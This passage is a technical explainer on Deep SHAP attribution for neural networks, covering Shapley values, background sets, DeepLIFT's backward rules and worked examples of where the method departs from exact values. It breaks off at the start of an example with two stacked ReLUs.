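# Deep SHAP for neural networks: attribution from a projection layer, in logits or probabilities, and its limits

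## Shapley values and feature attribution

Deep SHAP is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It compares the network's output for one input with its output for some reference data and divides the difference among the input's features in positive or negative shares. These shares approximate Shapley values, a rule for dividing a joint payoff that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced Deep SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as part of the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) framework. In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the use of Shapley's rule on classifiers to earlier work by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who estimated the values by sampling.

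### Attributing one prediction

A model f turns n feature values, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a medical record, into a single number. An attribution is the share of the difference between that number and the model's output on a reference input that a method assigns to one feature. It is local, meaning it concerns one prediction, so a feature that raises the output for one patient may lower it for another.

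In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, the obvious attribution for feature i is βᵢxᵢ, which measures the effect of the feature having the value xᵢ rather than zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary this zero can be, using a linear model whose features are height, weight and gender. For the same man and the same prediction, gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1.

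Lundberg and Lee gave the common form of such explanations a definition. An additive explanation is a second, very simple model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. g returns the starting value φ₀ when every feature is absent and should return f(x) when every feature is present, so the attributions must sum to f(x) − φ₀. The literature calls this property local accuracy, efficiency, completeness or summation-to-delta; we call it additivity. Lundberg and Lee found that six earlier methods already had this form, including DeepLIFT, from which Deep SHAP takes its backward calculation.

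Additivity alone does not determine how much to attribute to each feature. If a model has two features and its output exceeds the starting value by 2, the attributions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−5, 7) all add up correctly.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule comes from cooperative game theory. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees work. A group S of employees is called a coalition, and the value function v gives the profit v(S) when that group works. The marginal contribution of employee i to S is the extra profit from adding that employee, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

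The trouble is that this contribution depends on who is already there. A second engineer may add little beside the first, and a salesperson adds nothing until somebody has made a product. Shapley's solution is to consider every order in which the employees could arrive, note what each one adds on arrival, and average over the orders. Many orders place the same group S ahead of employee i, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

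φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order of all n players. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! satisfy this, because the players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

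For a model, the features replace the employees, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

### The properties that single it out

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties that an explanation ought to have.

- Local accuracy: the starting value plus all the attributions equals f(x).
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input in question receives zero.
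- Consistency: suppose the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every coalition. Then the feature's attribution must not fall.

According to their Theorem 1, only one additive explanation satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and its attributions are the Shapley values. The theorem needs a correction, because Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. It is a rule that always takes the features in the same order and credits each with what it adds in that order. This rule has all three properties but is not Shapley's. Van Batenburg applies it to a game with two players in which either player alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 3. Although the players are interchangeable, the rule credits one with 2 and the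 other with 1, whereas Shapley's rule credits each with 1.5.

The missing condition is symmetry, which requires equal attributions for features that contribute equally to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee listed it in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) but dropped it in 2017 because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg restores symmetry, applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the input, and proves uniqueness from a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. Sarpong and Commey still state the result in its 2017 form.

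Van Batenburg also found an error in the formula printed with Theorem 1, which combines the weights for coalitions without feature i with differences for coalitions that include it. In one of his test cases, this formula gives attributions that sum to 1, when they should sum to 2 because the model's output is 2 and the starting value is 0. The formula above is correct, and Lundberg and Lee print it elsewhere in the same paper. Neither error does much to weaken the case for Shapley values, since few people would object to symmetry.

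The properties guarantee a unique attribution only for a given value function v, and they do not determine which value function to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because researchers build v from the model in several ways and obtain very different attributions, each of which is the Shapley value of its own game.

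### Running a network with features missing

The choice arises because a neural network cannot leave a feature out. Its first layer multiplies every input by a learned weight and adds up the products, so every input needs a number. Zero is still a value, and as the gender example showed, it may be a meaningful one. Training a separate network for each subset of features would avoid the problem, but the attributions would then describe many different networks instead of the one being explained.

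The simplest substitute is a baseline, b: one reference input whose values stand in for the absent features. An all-black image is a common choice. The value function is then

v(S) = f(features in S from x, the rest from b)

and computing it takes one run of the network on a spliced input. A single baseline has an awkward side effect, since a feature whose value equals its baseline value can receive no credit. With an all-black baseline, the black pixels of an image get nothing even when they matter to the classification.

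A background set reduces the dependence on any one reference. It is a collection of baselines, often a sample of the training data, and it leads to the marginal value function:

v(S) = average over all b in the background set of f(features in S from x, the rest from b)

The function keeps the values of the features in S, fills in the rest from each row of the background set in turn, and averages the model's outputs, whether or not the combined values could occur together. Many authors call this function "interventional". Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because the intervention changes only the model's inputs, not the things in the world they describe.

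The conditional value function takes account of dependence between features:

v(S) = expected value of f(X), given that X agrees with x on the features in S

Suppose a model uses body weight and body mass index, and S contains only weight. For a person of 120 kg, the marginal function combines 120 kg with every body mass index in the background set, including those of very thin people. The conditional function averages only over body mass index values that are plausible at 120 kg. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the conditional average as using only the rows of data that match x on S, while the marginal average uses all rows and replaces their values for S with those of x.

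The two functions are equal when the features are independent. Otherwise they generally produce different Shapley values, and researchers disagree about which treatment of correlated features is better. The marginal function is much easier to compute. Estimating the conditional function directly from data requires rows that match the known feature values, and there are soon too few of them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone in a dataset will share exactly. In practice the conditional distribution is unknown and has to be approximated. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still starts from this difficulty.

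Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. To make the calculation feasible, they then assumed that features are independent, which makes the conditional function equal to the marginal one. Deep SHAP approximates the Shapley values of the marginal function.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and one unit:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

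The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the input x = (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the two features form four possible coalitions.

| Features present | Input to the network | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0) | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (2, 1) | ReLU(2) = 2 |

The two features can be added in either order. If x1 comes first, it adds 1 to the output and x2 then adds another 1. If x2 comes first, it adds nothing, because the sum only reaches the threshold of the ReLU, and x1 then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a value of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and x2 a value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. These are the exact Shapley values, and they sum to 2, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0).

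Splitting the output into individual and joint parts gives the same numbers and shows where the half comes from. On its own x1 is worth 1 and x2 is worth 0, but together they are worth 2, so 1 unit appears only when both are present. Shapley's rule splits that joint unit equally, so x1 gets 1 + 0.5 and x2 gets 0 + 0.5. Any value function can be split into amounts that each appear only when all members of a particular group are present, and Sarpong and Commey use that fact to sketch the classical uniqueness proof. Symmetry forces an equal split within each group, players outside the group get nothing, and linearity (the values of a sum of games are the sums of the values) allows each player's shares to be added across groups.

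The background set can also include a second baseline, (2, 0). The input has the same x1 as this baseline, so the change in output from f(2, 0) = 1 to 2 is due entirely to x2, and the Shapley values are (0, 1). Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, prove that the Shapley values of the marginal function are the average of the values for the separate baselines. Here the average of (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) is (0.75, 0.75). These values sum to 1.5, which is the output of 2 minus the average baseline output of 0.5.

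Averaging the baselines before computing the Shapley values, instead of averaging the Shapley values afterwards, gives a different result. The mean of the two baselines is (1, 0), and the Shapley values against that single point are (1, 1), which sum to 2 instead of 1.5. The two procedures would agree for a linear model, but they differ here because the ReLU is nonlinear.

The background set also determines which comparison the attributions explain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When they used a sample of the general population as the baseline, age and gender received much of the credit. When they used only older men, gender received no credit, age received less and physical activity received much more.

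### The cost of exact values

With n features, each either present or absent, there are 2ⁿ coalitions. The example above needed four. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions and twenty make 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact enumeration at about twenty features. The network must run once per coalition for every baseline, so explaining one prediction with twenty features and a background set of 1,000 rows takes about a billion runs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features and about 10²³⁶ coalitions.

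For some models, such as linear ones, formulas based on the model's structure avoid the enumeration, but no efficient exact method is known for neural networks in general. Sampling feature orders at random gives a noisy estimate. Deep SHAP instead propagates contributions backwards through the layers, once per baseline, which introduces a systematic error.

### Terms for outputs, layers and averages

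The function f must return one number, which for a classifier can be a logit or a probability. A logit is the unbounded score a network computes just before its final step. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns a single logit z into a probability p between 0 and 1, so z equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With several classes, the softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities add up to 1.

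A projection layer is a learned linear map, h = Wx + b, that takes a vector x to a space with a different dimension or meaning. W is a matrix of weights, and b is a vector of constants, not a baseline.

A feature's mean absolute attribution is the average absolute value of its attributions over a dataset. Practitioners use it to score the feature's importance to the model as a whole.

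## How Deep SHAP passes credit backwards through a network

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network for every coalition because the formula uses only the model's outputs. Deep SHAP also uses the network's intermediate computations. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and the Shapley values for most individual operations are easy to write down. Deep SHAP computes these values for each operation and combines them from the output back to the input. For one input and one baseline, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

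The backward calculation comes from DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to address a weakness of gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, so it is zero where the output is flat. In their example, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. DeepLIFT finds their contribution because it compares the input with a baseline that may be far from it.

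### Differences and multipliers

The algorithm begins with a forward pass on the input x and another on the baseline b, and it records the activation of every unit (the number the unit outputs) in both. The difference for a unit t is

Δt = (activation of t on x) − (activation of t on b)

The user chooses only the baseline input, and the baseline activations of the hidden units follow from it.

A layer's constants are the same in the input and baseline passes, so they cancel in the difference and receive no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues show why this is useful, using the example of a ReLU applied to the input minus 10. When the input is 10.1, the output is 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the input credits the input with 10.1 and the constant with −10, but gives both zero credit when the input is just below 10. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 credits the input with 0.1, and this credit grows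 continuously from zero as the input rises above 10.

Let C(s, t) be the part of Δt that the method attributes to unit s. The multiplier is that part per unit of change in s:

m(s, t) = C(s, t) / Δs

It resembles a slope, but one measured over the whole distance from the baseline to the input.

### A rule for each kind of layer

Each kind of layer needs a rule for dividing Δt among the units that feed into t.

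In a linear layer, t is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs s₁, …, sₙ, so Δt = w₁Δs₁ + … + wₙΔsₙ. Input sᵢ contributes wᵢΔsᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. This rule applies to fully connected layers, convolutions and projection layers.

A nonlinearity such as a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid has a single input, so that input must account for the entire change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues' Rescale rule therefore sets the multiplier to Δt/Δs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) interprets this ratio as the average gradient of the nonlinearity between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT also has a more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

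Max pooling takes the largest of several inputs, for instance the strongest response in a small patch of an image. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to improve on the gradient here, which passes all the credit to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee proposed using the exact Shapley values of the maximum. They illustrate the difference with three men who earn money according to the best score any of them achieves. The men score 5, 4 and 0, and the group receives $5. The gradient credits the first man with the whole $5. Shapley's rule splits the first $4 equally between the first and second men, because either of them alone would have secured it, and gives the last dollar to the first man, so the men receive $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, and their answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with those of DeepLIFT.

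Enumerating coalitions to divide credit among the M inputs of a max function takes on the order of M × 2ᴹ steps. Lundberg and Lee reduce this to about M² by sorting the inputs first. Each input's multiplier is its share of the credit divided by the input's difference from its baseline value.

All three rules give exact Shapley values for the layer on its own. Any error arises when Deep SHAP joins the layers.

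### The chain rule

Suppose that the inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, which in turn feed the output t. The multiplier from an input to the output is a sum over all the hidden units between them:

m(xᵢ, t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, t)

Applying this repeatedly, starting at the output, gives a multiplier for every feature. The attribution of feature i is its multiplier times its difference, m(xᵢ, t) × (xᵢ − bᵢ).

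For example, the saturated output from above can be computed as 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is a hidden unit. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the ReLU's argument falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while h falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The Rescale multiplier is therefore 1/2. The weights from each input to h and from h to the output are all −1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Both attributions are 1/2, and they sum to the output of 1.

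Lundberg and Lee wrote the same procedure in terms of SHAP values. In their diagram, y₁ and y₂ are the inputs, the functions f₁ and f₂ turn them into hidden values x₁ and x₂, and f₃ computes the output from these. E denotes an average over the data. Their equations 13 to 16 are:

(13) m(xⱼ, f₃) = φⱼ(f₃, x) / (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

(14) m(yᵢ, fⱼ) = φᵢ(fⱼ, y) / (yᵢ − E[yᵢ]), for j = 1, 2

(15) m(yᵢ, f₃) = Σⱼ m(yᵢ, fⱼ) × m(xⱼ, f₃)

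(16) φᵢ(f₃, y) ≈ m(yᵢ, f₃) × (yᵢ − E[yᵢ])

The paper prints φᵢ in equation 13, but the index has to match that of xⱼ. Equations 13 and 14 turn the Shapley values of each component into multipliers, equation 15 is the chain rule, and equation 16 turns the result back into attributions. Only equation 16 has an approximation sign. A multiplier describes only the change from the baseline to the input, whereas the Shapley values of the whole network also depend on what happens when only some features change.

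The notation doesn't specify whether E[xⱼ] for a hidden unit means its average activation over the data or its activation when the network receives the average input. The two usually differ in a nonlinear network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee say the 2017 paper introduced the method so briefly that it is hard to know exactly what it entails. They take it to be DeepLIFT with the average input as its baseline.

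### Why every layer has the same total

The recursion of Chen, Lundberg and Lee makes the bookkeeping explicit. They write the model as a series of steps h₁, h₂, …, hₖ, where fᵢ is the combined result of the first i steps. For one baseline b, the attributions are:

ψᵏ = φ̂(hₖ, x, b)

ψⁱ = φ̂(hᵢ, x, b) × ( ψⁱ⁺¹ ⊘ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b)) ), for i = k − 1, …, 1

Here ψⁱ is the list of attributions for the inputs to step i, and ψ¹ contains the attributions for the original features. The matrix φ̂(hᵢ, x, b) has a row for each input to step i and a column for each output. Each entry is the part of the change in that output that the step's rule attributes to that input. The symbol ⊘ means element-by-element division of two lists, so the large bracket is a list of multipliers.

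Their proof of additivity starts at the output and works backwards. The rule for the last step divides up the whole change in the output, so ψᵏ sums to fₖ(x) − fₖ(b). Now suppose that ψⁱ⁺¹ has this sum. Column c of the matrix for step i adds up to the change in that step's output c, because the step's rule is additive too. Summing ψⁱ over all inputs therefore gives

Σ over c of (change in c) × ψⁱ⁺¹(c) / (change in c) = Σ over c of ψⁱ⁺¹(c)

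The change cancels, so ψⁱ has the same sum as ψⁱ⁺¹. By induction, the attributions at every layer sum to fₖ(x) − fₖ(b). When averaged over a background set, they sum to fₖ(x) minus the average baseline output. Because this holds at every layer, a hidden layer such as a projection layer can have a complete attribution of its own.

The steps can also be separate models. Chen, Lundberg and Lee apply their version, Generalized DeepSHAP, to chains of models. For example, a bank's risk model may take a credit score from another company's model as an input. They use the Rescale rule for neural networks and exact methods for linear models and decision trees.

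The proof requires an additive rule for every step, and none of the rules above covers a step that multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2). Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). If the backward pass uses the Rescale rule at each ReLU and the ordinary gradient at the multiplication, each input receives 1, so the attributions sum to 2. Shapley's rule for a product of two factors that both rise from 0 to 1 would give 1/2 to each. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT did not produce meaningful results for recurrent networks in which gates multiply signals. Transformer attention layers also multiply activations.

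Software can cause the same failure in a network that has no such steps. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals ordinary backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio Δt/Δs. Programmers can therefore reuse existing gradient code and override only the nonlinear operations. They usually do this by keeping a list of operations to override, according to tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a documentation page from a genomics software package. A nonlinearity missing from the list keeps its ordinary gradient, and the attributions come out wrong. If the ReLU in the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), were missing, the gradient at (2, 1) would be 1 for each input. The attributions against (0, 0) would then be (2, 1), which sum to 3 although the output rises by only 2. DeepExplainer, the SHAP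 package's implementation of Deep SHAP, checks additivity by default.

### Units that do not change

The ratio Δt/Δs is undefined when Δs is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the gradient when a unit is close to its baseline value, because the ratio approaches the derivative as Δs shrinks. Chen, Lundberg and Lee define any division by zero in their recursion as 0.

The choice does not affect the total, because a unit that has not changed has zero attribution under the rules above. (The printed proof assumes this when it cancels the differences.) But it can change the attributions of the features that feed into the unit. Consider f(x) = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The increases in x1 and x2 cancel, so the argument of the ReLU is 1 in both cases and Δs is zero. If the linear part and the ReLU are separate steps, setting the ratio to 0 gives attributions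 of (0, 0), while setting it to the gradient, which is 1 here, gives (1, −1). The second pair are the exact Shapley values, because adding x1 raises the output by 1 and adding x2 lowers it by 1, whichever comes first.

Using the gradient also avoids a sudden jump in the attributions. For the input (1, 0.999), the ratio is 1 and the attributions are (1, −0.999). Increasing x2 to 1 would make both attributions drop to zero under the convention of Chen, Lundberg and Lee. They state that their recursion is exact when every step is linear, but this kind of cancellation is an exception. If one linear step computes x1 − x2 and the next passes the result on unchanged, the input (1, 1) receives (0, 0) instead of (1, −1).

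Such exact ties should be rare with continuous measurements and more common with binary or count data. An additivity check cannot detect them, since (0, 0) and (1, −1) have the same sum. The DeepExplainer documentation does not specify which convention the software follows or which rule it uses for max pooling, so users who depend on either have to read the code.

### One average baseline or an average over baselines

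The running example shows why the 2017 version of Deep SHAP and the current one produce different attributions. The input is again (2, 1), where f = 2, and the background set now contains two baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Relative to (0, 0), the argument of the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The features changed by 2 and 1, so their attributions are 4/3 and 2/3. Relative to (1, 1), the argument and the output both rise from 1 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. Only x1 changed, so its attribution is 1 and that of x2 is 0.

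| Baseline | Multiplier of the ReLU | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two attributions | | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the average baseline | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The average baseline output is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the attributions ought to sum to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Averaging the attributions gives this total. The average baseline gives 2, because the network's output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0. That point lies exactly on the threshold of the ReLU, and between it and the input the unit behaves like a linear function. The calculation never encounters the flat part, which covers a third of the change in the ReLU's argument between (0, 0) and the input. (The attributions 4/3 and 2/3 are themselves approximate, since the exact values against (0, 0) are 1.5 and 0.5.)

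Lundberg and Lee arrived at the average baseline by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. Linearity allowed them to replace the average of many outputs with the output for one average input. For a network with ReLUs, this assumption leaves out the nonlinearity that makes the network hard to explain.

Averaging over several baselines predates the 2017 version of Deep SHAP. Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended computing DeepLIFT scores against multiple references in some cases. For models that classify DNA sequences, they either used a single artificial reference holding the expected frequency of each letter at every position, or averaged the results over many shuffled copies of the original sequence. Chen, Lundberg and Lee later gave this practice a theoretical basis by proving that exact Shapley values average over baselines. DeepExplainer now averages over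 background samples, and its documentation gives the total attribution as f(x) − E[f(x)], the output minus the average output. A paper that used the software and cites the 2017 article for its method may therefore report attributions computed differently from the way the article describes.

### How the background changes the answer

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used an all-black image because the background is black.

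Black can be part of the object in a colour photograph. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 75.56% test accuracy. They explained its predictions once against an all-black image and once against 1,000 random training images. They then added up the absolute attributions for each pixel's three colour channels and grouped the pixels by brightness. Dark pixels received very little attribution against the black image, even though there were many of them, but a large amount against the training images. Two other attribution methods showed the same bias with the black baseline.

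Much of this follows from the final multiplication by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel against a black baseline but not against most training images. The experiment therefore confirms an effect built into the formula, but does not establish that the new amounts are right. The authors judged them more sensible only qualitatively.

Even with 1,000 baselines, someone has to choose which 1,000 to use. In the mortality example, where the background was either the general population or older men, Chen, Lundberg and Lee then automated this choice. They used k-means to divide the people in the data into eight clusters by age and gender, and compared each person with the members of the nearest cluster. For men aged 62 to 75, the attributions for age were then centred around zero, gender no longer mattered, and the other features were ranked differently by importance.

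To test the two sets of attributions, they replaced each man's features one at a time with the average for older men, starting with the feature with the largest attribution, and tracked the network's predictions. If the attributions describe the model well, removing features with positive attributions should lower the predicted risk quickly. Attributions computed against older men did substantially better than those computed against the general population. But the test also uses the average older man as its replacement, which favours the older-men baseline. The result shows that the matched background is better for explaining why a man's risk differs from that of other older men. The general background is still the right one for explaining why his risk differs from that of the whole population.

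The authors recommend clustering by features that people cannot change, such as age and gender. The attributions then go mainly to features on which comparable people differ. Because the baselines resemble the person more closely, the marginal value function may also create fewer implausible combinations of features.

### How many baselines are enough

The number of passes through the network is proportional to the number of baselines. With 20 features and 1,000 baselines, Deep SHAP needs 1,000 backward passes and about as many forward passes for each prediction, while exact enumeration needs roughly a billion runs. The DeepExplainer documentation describes 100 random samples as good and 1,000 as very good, and advises against passing the whole training set because of the computation required. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions.

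The most detailed measurements come from Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a network with two hidden layers to predict deaths in hospital from the intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. They then used DeepExplainer to explain its predictions for 13,476 admissions not used in training. For each background size between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 random background sets and repeated all the explanations with each set. The spread of the results shows how much an attribution depends on which background set was drawn.

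The variance fell for all 21 features as the background grew. For age, the sum of the variances over all admissions was 153.3 with 100 baselines, 22.2 with 500 and 11.2 with 1,000. Between 100 and 1,000 baselines, the variance fell by a factor of 5 for heart rate and 23 for sodium, with a median of about 13 across the features. This is close to the tenfold reduction that sampling theory predicts, since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The standard deviation shrinks with 1/√N, which the DeepExplainer documentation mistakenly gives as the rate for the variance. Going from 100 baselines to 1,000 therefore makes the typical fluctuation three to four times smaller.

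Whether 100 baselines are enough depends on how the results will be used. Yuan and colleagues ranked features by the sum of their absolute attributions and compared the rankings from different background sets. They split each ranking into quarters and measured how much the corresponding quarters overlapped using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.87 with 100 baselines and 0.92 with 1,000, so features mostly stayed in the same quarter whichever baselines were drawn.

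The exact order was far less stable. They measured this by adapting BLEU, a machine translation score, to count how many neighbouring pairs of features appear in the same order in both rankings. The score averaged 0.43 with 100 baselines and 0.64 with 1,000. These averages overstate the agreement, because the score takes the fourth root of the proportion of matching pairs. A quarter in which half of the pairs match scores 0.84, so an average of 0.43 means that many quarters had no matching pairs. The middle of the ranking was less stable than the top and bottom.

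Yuan and colleagues conclude that the background should be as large as computing time allows, and suggest timing a trial run with 100 baselines to estimate how long a larger background would take. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one small network, so the thresholds may not apply to images or larger models. For any model, Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend repeating the explanation with several independent draws of the background set and checking whether the attributions agree. Agreement shows that the sample is large enough for the population it came from, but a larger sample cannot correct a poor choice of population.

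## How far the result departs from exact Shapley values

Averaging over more baselines makes Deep SHAP attributions steadier, but it does not generally remove the difference between each baseline's attributions and the exact Shapley values. For the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with the input (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Deep SHAP gives (4/3, 2/3), while the exact values are (1.5, 0.5). Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe their version of the method as biased for this reason and regard the bias as a trade-off for its speed.

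### One slope for every feature

The rules for the linear step and the ReLU are each exact, so the error comes from chaining them. The Rescale rule uses the ReLU's average slope over the full move from −1 to 2, which is 2/3, for both features. The Shapley calculation adds the features one at a time, so the part of the ReLU that each feature moves across depends on the order.

| Order | Feature added | Argument of the ReLU | Change in output | Slope |
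|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | x1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1, then x2 | x2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | x2 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, then x1 | x1 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average slope is 3/4 for x1 and 1/2 for x2. Multiplying these by the changes of 2 and 1 gives the exact values.

Sarpong and Commey state that Deep SHAP is exact for linear models and for compositions of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The claim about ReLU layers is false in general, since the running example is a linear layer followed by a ReLU, with one fixed baseline, and its attributions are not exact. The claim does hold in special cases. If only one feature differs from the baseline, additivity guarantees that the attributions are exact. If no ReLU crosses its threshold on any of the spliced inputs, the network behaves like a linear function on all of them, and Rescale is exact apart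 from the ties discussed earlier.

Rescale can differ from the exact Shapley values even when a ReLU unit is active on both the baseline and the input. An example is ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 2). The argument is 1 on the baseline and 2 on the input, so the unit is active on both and Rescale gives (3, −2). But changing only x2 to its input value lowers the argument to −1 and switches the unit off, so the exact Shapley values are (2.5, −1.5).

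With several baselines, Deep SHAP averages the attributions, so their errors are averaged too. For the background set of (0, 0) and (1, 1), Deep SHAP gave attributions of (7/6, 1/3) for the running example, while the exact Shapley values are (5/4, 1/4). Each attribution is wrong by 1/12, half the error against (0, 0) alone, because the comparison with (1, 1) changes only x1 and is exact. Drawing more baselines from the same population makes the average error more stable but does not move it towards zero.

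### When contributions cancel

The running example misplaces only a sixth of a unit. The error can be much larger when one feature raises the argument of a ReLU and another lowers it. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers with a single ReLU:

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 1). Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

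The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1. x1 affects the output directly with a weight of 1 and through the ReLU with a weight of −1, so its multiplier is 0. x2 enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the minus sign in front of the ReLU makes its multiplier +1. The attributions are therefore (0, 1). x1 receives no attribution, although the output would stay at 0 without it.

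The result also depends on how the network computes the function. The smaller of two numbers is their sum minus the larger:

min(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − max(x1, x2)

Lundberg and Lee's exact rule for the maximum assigns 1.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. Subtracting these from the direct contributions of 2 and 1 gives the correct attributions of 0.5 each. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Exact Shapley values satisfy it because they depend only on a network's outputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method does not guarantee it.

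### Splitting a unit's inputs into groups

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule corrects the attributions for the first version of the minimum. It divides the contributions to a ReLU's argument into a positive group and a negative group, then averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added. Here x1 is the positive group, contributing +2, and x2 is the negative group, contributing −1. If the positive group is added first, the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1. If the negative group is added first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1. The average effects are +1.5 for the positive group and −0.5 for the negative group. The formula subtracts the ReLU, so x1 receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and x2 receives −(−0.5) = 0.5.

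Chen, Lundberg and Lee treat Rescale and RevealCancel as cases of a K-partition approximation, which applies to a linear step followed by a nonlinearity. The approximation divides the inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their linear contributions. Rescale uses one group, while RevealCancel uses two, with zero as the threshold between them.

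In the running example, both features raise the argument of the ReLU, so the negative group is empty and RevealCancel gives the same inexact answer as Rescale. A threshold of 1 would put x1, which contributes 2, and x2, which contributes exactly 1, in separate groups, making the calculation exact. But a threshold that separates the features well at one unit may not do so at the next.

Using more groups is the general remedy, but a unit with K groups needs 2ᴷ evaluations of its nonlinearity, which is 4 for two groups and 1,024 for ten. Giving every input its own group is therefore feasible for a unit with five inputs but not for one with 500.

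Even exact values at every layer would not make the whole calculation exact. Consider a network with two ReLUs in sequence:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1)

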